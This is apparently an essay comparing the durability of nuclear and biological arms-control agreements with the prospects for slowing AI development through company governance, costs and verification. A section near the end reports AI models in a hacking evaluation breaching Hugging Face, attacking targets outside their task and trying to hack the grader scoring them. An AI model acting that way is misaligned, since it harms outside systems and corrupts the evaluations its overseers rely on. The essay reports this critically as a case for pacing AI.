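| **Limited Test Ban Treaty** | 1963 | In force | None | Yes, apart from leaks from underground tests. France and China never joined, and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** | 1972 | Ended June 2002 | US withdrawal, to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran | Mostly. The Soviet Union built an illegal radar, then dismantled it |
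| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | In force | None | Not the Soviet Union |
| **INF Treaty** | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | Ended August 2019 | US withdrawal, after charges of Russian violation | Both sides destroyed their missiles. Russia later built a new one, according to NATO |
| **Reciprocal unilateral cuts** | 1991 | Partly in place | No formal end | The United States mostly did. Russia's record is unclear |
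| **South Africa's disarmament** | 1989–91 | Still no nuclear weapons | None | Yes |
| **New START** | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 | Time limit, with no successor | Almost entirely on numbers, but Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and within about two years was building a programme far larger than the one Nixon had closed. Its planners hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

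The convention made cheating fairly safe because it provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs were little help in telling them apart.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's toxin ban, found this plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention had been in the city for thirteen years, but the convention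 gave other countries no right to inspect the site.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons too. They assumed Nixon's unilateral step was a trick. In December 1991 Alibek visited former weapons sites in the United States, including Pine Bluff, and found that the programme had ended. He wrote that the trip changed his mind, and he soon left for America. Nixon had made the decision 22 years earlier, so an inspection visit in the 1970s might have done more to convince the Soviets than the announcement did.

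Alibek wrote that Gorbachev signed a five-year plan to expand the programme during the period when he was proposing to abolish nuclear weapons. In October 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the work, and in May 1990 the American and British ambassadors confronted Gorbachev's aides. Gorbachev did not admit to the violation. He may have feared his generals, or that a confession would wreck his other agreements, but a leader who believes in restraint for one weapon evidently may not extend that belief to another.

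Boris Yeltsin, president of Russia after the Soviet collapse, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The US government still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

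### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had the inspectors that the biological convention lacked, until their thirteen years of visits ran out in 2001.

Trachtenberg's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a symposium at which former US officials criticised arms control. One of them, Christopher Ford, who had overseen arms control at the State Department during Donald Trump's first term, described how the treaty ended. By his account, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. The Obama administration learned of it not long afterwards but did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014, and then did little except complain. By early 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. The Trump administration began research on American missiles of the same class and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

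The US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile designed to be launched from ships from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia flew the new missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, land-based missile with a range the treaty banned.

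Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire cruise missiles. NATO accepted the American account. Ford complains that France and Germany took painfully long to do so because they feared that agreeing would end the treaty.

American interests had changed too. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of medium-range missiles, and some US officials wanted similar weapons in Asia. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could have missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. Russia's violation gave Washington a good reason to leave when some people there already wanted to. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

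Both countries now have such weapons. Russia fired a new medium-range ballistic missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The US Army has sent its Typhon launcher, which the treaty would also have banned, to the Philippines and, for an exercise in autumn 2025, to Japan. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Russia has threatened to respond if the launchers return to Japan.

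### New START and what followed it

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years in 2021, two weeks after he became president. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined the talks. He later clarified that Russia would stay within the limits, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts.

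It seems he very nearly did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes later State Department reports, which found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". The report for 2024 added that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of that year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered the offer. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued in an essay described by RFE/RL that limiting only two countries no longer made sense, because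 China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China says the two countries with the largest arsenals must cut first.

Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no such agreement. In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The following week, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

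Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated Reagan's line that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is skeptical of this promise because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. There were still no negotiations on limits in December.

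### Nuclear testing

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Putin had just announced tests of two new delivery systems, and Trump did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights. In February 2026 an under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, said the president had been referring to secret explosions by Russia and China. Yeaw added, in remarks reported by Space War, that nobody was planning to return to huge tests in the atmosphere.

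The 1963 treaty permits underground tests, so the United States could carry out the order without breaking the treaty. The order threatens the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. That treaty has never entered into force because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway. The last American test was in 1992, and only North Korea has openly tested this century.

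DiNanno's main evidence was an event near China's old test site on 22 June 2020. American officials think China set off an explosion equal to about 10 tons of TNT, in a way that muffled the seismic signal. China denies the charge. The organisation that monitors the test ban recorded two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not tell what had caused them. It can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Inspectors could visit the site only once the treaty is in force.

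According to a planning document cited in Kimball's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, intends to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. Its own laboratories, however, see no technical need for explosions. In August, Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026) reported Yeaw's view that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia said the same month that it still observed its moratorium, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that no outside body had confirmed the American accusations by October.

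### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without a signed agreement.

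They also did not agree on a way to check compliance. Russia says it cut its short-range weapons by about three quarters, but the United States doubts that it made all the cuts it promised. Russia still has far more of these weapons than the United States, a gap that DiNanno called an "intolerable disadvantage". Since 2023, Russia has said that it keeps some of them in Belarus. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of Bush's decision. Acting quickly and informally made the cuts possible in 1991, but it also left each government free to decide what its promise meant.

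### What helps a result to last

The seven cases are too few for a statistical test and concern very different weapons, but they cast doubt on some common explanations.

Destroying weapons looks like the most useful protection, because it makes a change of policy slow. South Africa would need years to rebuild its bombs, although it still has the highly enriched uranium from them. New START mostly led the United States and Russia to store warheads rather than destroy them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, each deployed arsenal might nearly double.

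Even destroying weapons removes only those particular weapons. Russia got around the INF Treaty by building a new missile rather than hiding old ones. Robert Joseph, who worked on the treaty, told Trachtenberg's symposium that the Soviet negotiator asked to keep the SS-20 launch vehicles for farm work, with a few inches sawn off, and that the vehicles later went to a nuclear-armed ally, which he did not name.

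Inspection does not predict whether a treaty survives. The INF Treaty and New START had the most thorough inspections on the list and have both ended, while the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspections and are still in force. This is partly because governments insist on inspectors when they distrust each other and the weapons matter, which also makes a treaty harder to sustain. Inspection does seem to discourage cheating. Russia's first illegal tests came seven years after the INF inspectors had left, though inspectors could visit only listed sites and might have missed a new missile anyway. New START's limits held without inspectors for its last six years, mainly because satellites can count missile silos and submarines. Satellites cannot check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in the same way, because they cannot see what is inside a fermenter.

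Ratification makes it harder to join a treaty, but not to leave one. The US Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by large majorities, but George W. Bush left the first and Trump the second, each with six months' notice and no Senate vote. The Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999, yet the United States has still not resumed nuclear testing. The number of members also matters. A treaty between two countries ends as soon as either leaves, while one with nearly 190 members, like the Biological Weapons Convention, can survive the loss of several. This difference alone may explain some of the surviving agreements' longevity.

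A country may be unable to restart a weapons programme quickly once the people who know how to make the weapon have retired or changed jobs. This probably helped South Africa's disarmament last, because its small team dispersed. It did little to preserve the INF Treaty, which let both countries keep making cruise missiles for ships, so the Americans only had to put one on a truck to have a ground-launched missile again. The Soviet Union kept its expertise in biological weapons by using its programme to train a new generation of specialists.

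Public norms have influenced what governments say more reliably than what they do. No government admits to having biological weapons, but the Soviet Union made them anyway and worked hard to hide them. The norm against atmospheric testing is stronger, perhaps because fallout harms the tester's own citizens and the tests can't be hidden. Even Yeaw, who defended a return to testing, ruled out atmospheric tests. A norm may also outlast its treaty. Michaela Dodge, another speaker at the symposium, complained that American missile defences are still too weak almost 25 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and blamed an ideology that had outlasted it. The difficulty of intercepting missiles is probably at least as important a reason.

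Successors' beliefs mattered most where one person could end the agreement. Obama and Trump faced the same Russian missile, but only Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty. Trump declined to extend New START in 2020, and Biden extended it almost as soon as he took office. But it's hard to tell which of Trump's beliefs shaped his decisions. Kimball recalls that Trump told an interviewer in 1990 that nuclear war was the "ultimate catastrophe". In November 2025 Bidgood noted that Trump had spoken of not wanting New START to expire and suggested there might be deals to make. Three months later Trump let it lapse. He may sincerely fear nuclear war but not think this treaty made it less likely, and a leader's fear of nuclear weapons doesn't protect an inherited treaty unless the leader also believes in the agreement.

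The commitments that lasted differ from the rest mainly in how little the parties wanted what they gave up. The 1963 treaty still allowed them to test underground. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept its nuclear ones, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons after its enemy had withdrawn. The ABM, INF and New START treaties all limited weapons that at least one party later wanted more of. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons, and it violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Restraint based on calculated self-interest can therefore last a long time, but only until the parties' calculations change.

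### Do limits bind only the honest?

Sceptics draw a harsher conclusion from the same record. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, calls it a myth that others will follow if the United States shows restraint. Dodge cites the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" because enemies cannot agree on limits that matter and friends do not need them. The sceptics say that democracies obey treaties in good faith, while dictatorships cheat and dare them to respond. In 1961 Fred Iklé asked what a government would do after detecting a violation. When the INF Treaty was violated, there was almost no response for several years.

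Susan Koch, another former official, compared four violations: Germany's after the First World War, Iraq's, North Korea's, and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the ABM Treaty. Only the Soviet case ended well. The Reagan and Bush administrations demanded for more than six years that Moscow dismantle the radar, and under Gorbachev it finally gave in. Koch acknowledges that studying only violations skews the sample toward failure, but she replies that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. That is fair, but a small or temporary violation can leave most of an agreement's benefit intact.

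New START is the best evidence against Gray. Russia stayed at or very near the limits through four years of war in Ukraine, when its relations with Washington were as hostile as at any time since the Cold War. A sceptic can answer that the limits suited Putin. Ford argues something similar about Putin's offer to extend them, which he thinks was meant to stop the United States from adding the warheads it needs to deter Russia and China together. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate that without limits Russia could add warheads faster. Ford and Gottemoeller disagree about who would win a race, and a limit can be worth having for both sides when neither is sure it would win.

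The sceptics' strongest example is the biological weapons convention, which gave the world false comfort for twenty years. Yet the United States lost little by obeying it. A government takes a much bigger risk when it gives up something valuable and has no way to check that others are complying.

A limit that eventually fails can still matter if it holds through a dangerous period. The last missiles banned by the INF Treaty were eliminated by June 1991, two months before the coup against Gorbachev. During the three days of the coup, when it was unclear who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, there were no Pershing missiles in Germany a few minutes from their targets, and Soviet commanders had no SS-20s that they might have fired for fear of losing them. The informal cuts that autumn gave Moscow a reason to bring its short-range nuclear weapons back to Russia from the other Soviet republics.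 It had done so by May 1992, and whatever Russia later did with those weapons, several newly independent countries did not inherit them.

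## How few people decide the pace of AI, and what limits them

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles that their governments had paid for and controlled. The most capable AI models belong to companies, and at several of these, one or two people can outvote all the other shareholders. AI therefore seems unusually open to individual persuasion, though a company may not be able to afford a slowdown even if one person can order it, and slowing down may achieve little if rivals carry on.

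### Who controls the companies

Many technology founders keep shares that carry extra votes. According to Webull, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes in 2025, though neither was its chief executive.

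Executives, not shareholders, decide what a lab trains, and they answer to a board of directors. Voting control matters because it protects the executive who holds it. If Zuckerberg paused Meta's AI work for a year, angry investors could sell their shares but not remove him.

OpenAI has no controlling founder. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. A four-person safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a model's release. But such formal powers can fail when people use them. In November 2023 four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

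Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, uses one to elect most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust, which began in 2023, was at first to choose only one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

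Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. A disagreement over slowing down could therefore hand the decision to outside investors, who would probably like the idea least. The founders' share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company.

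The trust had four members in October 2026: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

| Company | Who has the final say | Fewest people needed, roughly |
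|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| SpaceX | Musk | 1 |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 2 |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, and trustees who choose most directors | 4 |
| OpenAI | The foundation's board | 5 |

The total is about thirteen people. This assumes an OpenAI board of eight, its approximate size in late 2025, and no conflict between Anthropic's founders and trustees.

Meta and SpaceX are more like the dictatorships in Jones and Olken's study than like a democracy with a Senate, so one person's change of mind could quickly become policy there and be reversed just as quickly.

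### What a president or party leader can order

No American law plainly allows a president to tell a private company to stop training a model. The White House's September 2026 accord with six companies is voluntary. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A company ordered to halt its research would cite that case.

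American presidents can influence the pace of AI indirectly. They can restrict exports of advanced chips, as the United States has done to China since 2022, but this slows foreign labs more than American ones. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets them require companies to fill government orders first and demand information from industry. Joe Biden used the act in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

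The government is also a customer, and it has used that position against a lab that set limits on its technology. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, though one ruling may not settle a dispute involving two laws. A company that slows down on its own may therefore have to resist pressure from its government as well as its competitors.

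China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Since August 2023 companies have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules exempt models that a company keeps to itself, so they control release more than research. Xi Jinping could probably extend them without waiting for a new law. It is less clear that he would want to, since the government is relying on AI for economic growth and military strength.

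### What a pause would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the base offering at about $81 billion. Anthropic's filings for the offering are better evidence than interviews with executives, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

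Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, says that in June the company had about $10.8 billion in sales under contract but not yet delivered. That is less than the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter.

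If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones, the pause might not hurt it at first. In the first half of the year it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, so a pause would free many chips. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which is much more expensive. The freed chips could replace some of those purchases.

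A long pause would be much riskier. The $448 billion in commitments comes to about $26 billion a quarter if spread evenly over the seventeen quarters to the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter and all of it went towards the commitments, those reserves would cover the gap for nearly four years. If half the revenue moved to rivals with newer models, they would last about two years. These are rough upper limits because they leave out salaries and other costs, although they also leave out money from the share sale.

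So Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, but not easily one long enough to drive its customers away. The company says in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Some of the suppliers would gain from a pause. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, all of which develop their own AI models. If Anthropic handed back computing capacity to save money, a rival could use the same chips to train a competing model.

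Outside investors cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no vote. Investors exert influence mainly through the share price. When it falls, raising money becomes more expensive and employees' stock loses value, which gives employees a reason to leave. The threat of losing staff was enough to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023.

The law gives Anthropic some protection if it puts safety ahead of profit, but does not oblige its directors to slow down. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who say this status leaves the company wide leeway to judge its own success. One of them, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who has also studied the political consequences of treaties for presidents,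 expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Anthropic's prospectus contains both the case for restraint and the case against it. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In Mowshowitz's reading, it also makes clear that Anthropic will not act alone to slow the pace of AI, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

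### What one lab's halt would buy

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

That estimate limits what a single lab can achieve by stopping. A halt by the leading lab delays each new capability by at most its lead over the next developer, however long the halt lasts. Kimi is three months behind, so the delay can be at most about three months, and it will be less if another closed lab is closer. If the leader stopped for a year and everyone else kept their recent pace, open-weight models would match its last public model after three months and be nine months ahead of it by the end of the year.

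If every closed lab stopped together but Moonshot continued, the delay would still be about three months. It would be longer for some abilities, such as hacking, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones.

If the leader halted, other developers might slow down too, because they learn from its published methods and sometimes train on its models' answers. But they would also gain its customers and perhaps some of its engineers. Labs also have stronger models that they have not released, so the best existing models are probably more than three months ahead of those anyone can download. Even three months could be enough time to fix a dangerous flaw, though hardly enough to negotiate a treaty.

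A slowdown of more than a few months would therefore need the agreement of the five American companies and China's leading developers, or of the governments that can restrain them. If each of the five companies and Beijing independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since each would be more willing to slow down if it expected the others to. Persuading one person can matter a good deal if it changes what the others expect, but one refusal could also undo the arrangement.

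### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the differences these works emphasise between the nuclear case and AI make restraint harder for AI.

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons from the start. F. W. de Klerk could dismantle South Africa's bombs in secret because the state owned them, and Nixon could close the army's biological weapons programme by ordering his defense secretary to do it. Private companies lead the development of AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that frontier labs can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. It also points out that AI fits badly into treaties that limit things states can define and count.

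AI models are harder to monitor than missiles. Satellites can find large data centres, as they can missile silos, but photographs cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect a data centre is more like a Soviet vaccine plant than a silo. Destroying missiles made the INF Treaty slow to reverse, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can destroy every copy once thousands of people have downloaded it. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, released models have no direct nuclear parallel.

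Inspection looks more promising. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear treaties. Weaker early versions missed secret sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker proposes checking the specialised chips that large training runs need. Inspectors would need methods that show whether a company is obeying a rule without exposing its data or software. Governments could start with a limited system and expand it, as Washington and Moscow did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

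Baker's comparison slightly overstates the success of nuclear arms control. The United States detected Russia's banned cruise missile, but the INF Treaty still collapsed, so detection helps only if someone is prepared to act on it. Chip inspections would also fail if developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

The greatest difference may be commercial value. The agreements that lasted mostly covered weapons that the parties did not much want, and nuclear explosives never had a large consumer market. AI brought Anthropic $17 billion in three months. Calculated restraint seems unlikely to cover AI as a whole while that continues. Narrow limits on abilities that few honest customers would pay for, such as help with designing a pathogen, have a better chance. For military AI, some of the scholars in Hatz's review similarly recommend limits on specific capabilities that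 both sides want to avoid and can check.

Hatz thinks the comparison still has some use despite these differences. Nuclear history can also show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One reading is that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An American proposal to freeze AI development while American labs are ahead would invite the same reply from China. Hatz adds that the early plans for international control make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. That is true, but because those plans failed, they are evidence only that leaders will consider such ideas, not that leaders will accept them.

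### Would a rival believe it?

Even a leader who sincerely chose restraint would have to convince the other side. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine one version of this problem, in which the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and a frightened rival might attack first. They ask how Washington could show that it would not use such an advantage. That promise concerns how AI is used, and keeping it would not require anyone to slow AI development.

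Their first difficulty is that a promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A government normally makes a promise believable by exposing itself to some harm if it breaks its word, such as damage to its reputation. But an aggressive government could accept that risk, wait until it was dominant, and then ignore the damage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States benefited.

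The second difficulty is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. A rival may believe that the current president is sincere and still see no reason to disarm, because it also has to trust future leaders. This weakens the case for relying on one leader's change of mind. A rival may also distrust the current president, as when Soviet scientists dismissed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick.

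Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. If a rival doubts that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would abuse its position, Washington would only need to make attacking look worse than waiting. They suggest measures such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, and building chips that prevent certain uses. Nobody has tested whether these would reassure a hostile government.

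A company has the same problem, and foreign governments may give its promises even less weight. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anthropic's trust can outlast its founders, which gives the company some protection if its leaders change their minds, but it gives Beijing no assurance about what the US government would do with Anthropic's models.

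## Heads of AI companies who changed their position

The two most famous people to change their minds about AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are scientists who could not have slowed it down. Both received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Language models had started doing things that he saw as signs of understanding, such as explaining jokes. He had also come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it.

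Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but in July 2023 he told the US Senate that it could now come within a few years or decades.

Hinton and Bengio had good reason not to say this, since it meant that their life's work might be dangerous, and both have stood by it. In October 2026 Bengio published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Their changes of mind are clearer than Reagan's or Gorbachev's, but neither man could order a slowdown. Hinton was a part-time researcher at Google who gave up his influence there when he left, and Bengio ran an academic institute in Montreal. AI development sped up after they spoke. Most of the people who could have ordered a slowdown did not ask for one until 2026, after an accident.

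### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reports that two models were involved, but many copies of a model can run at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them.

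Amodei, who runs a rival company, did not use the attack to make Anthropic look better. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and said that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which had disclosed three of them in July. Anthropic explained that its Mythos 5 model had stuck to its initial assumption that it was working in a simulation (Fortune, 2026).

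Both companies then paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's AI newsletter, connects that pause and OpenAI's new security controls to the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training and testing.

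### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei's essay went much further than these repairs. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he was worried by the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no worse behaved might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

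By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and add safeguards, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not propose to stop training. Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, he also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

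Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development on the day it was made, and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed too. Donald Trump dismissed the idea within two days.

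Altman's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took this position before either chief executive did. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), posted on 6 September, quotes his opinion that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If anyone brought the argument to Altman, Pachocki is a likely candidate, though no public record shows what the two said to each other.

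### What they had said before

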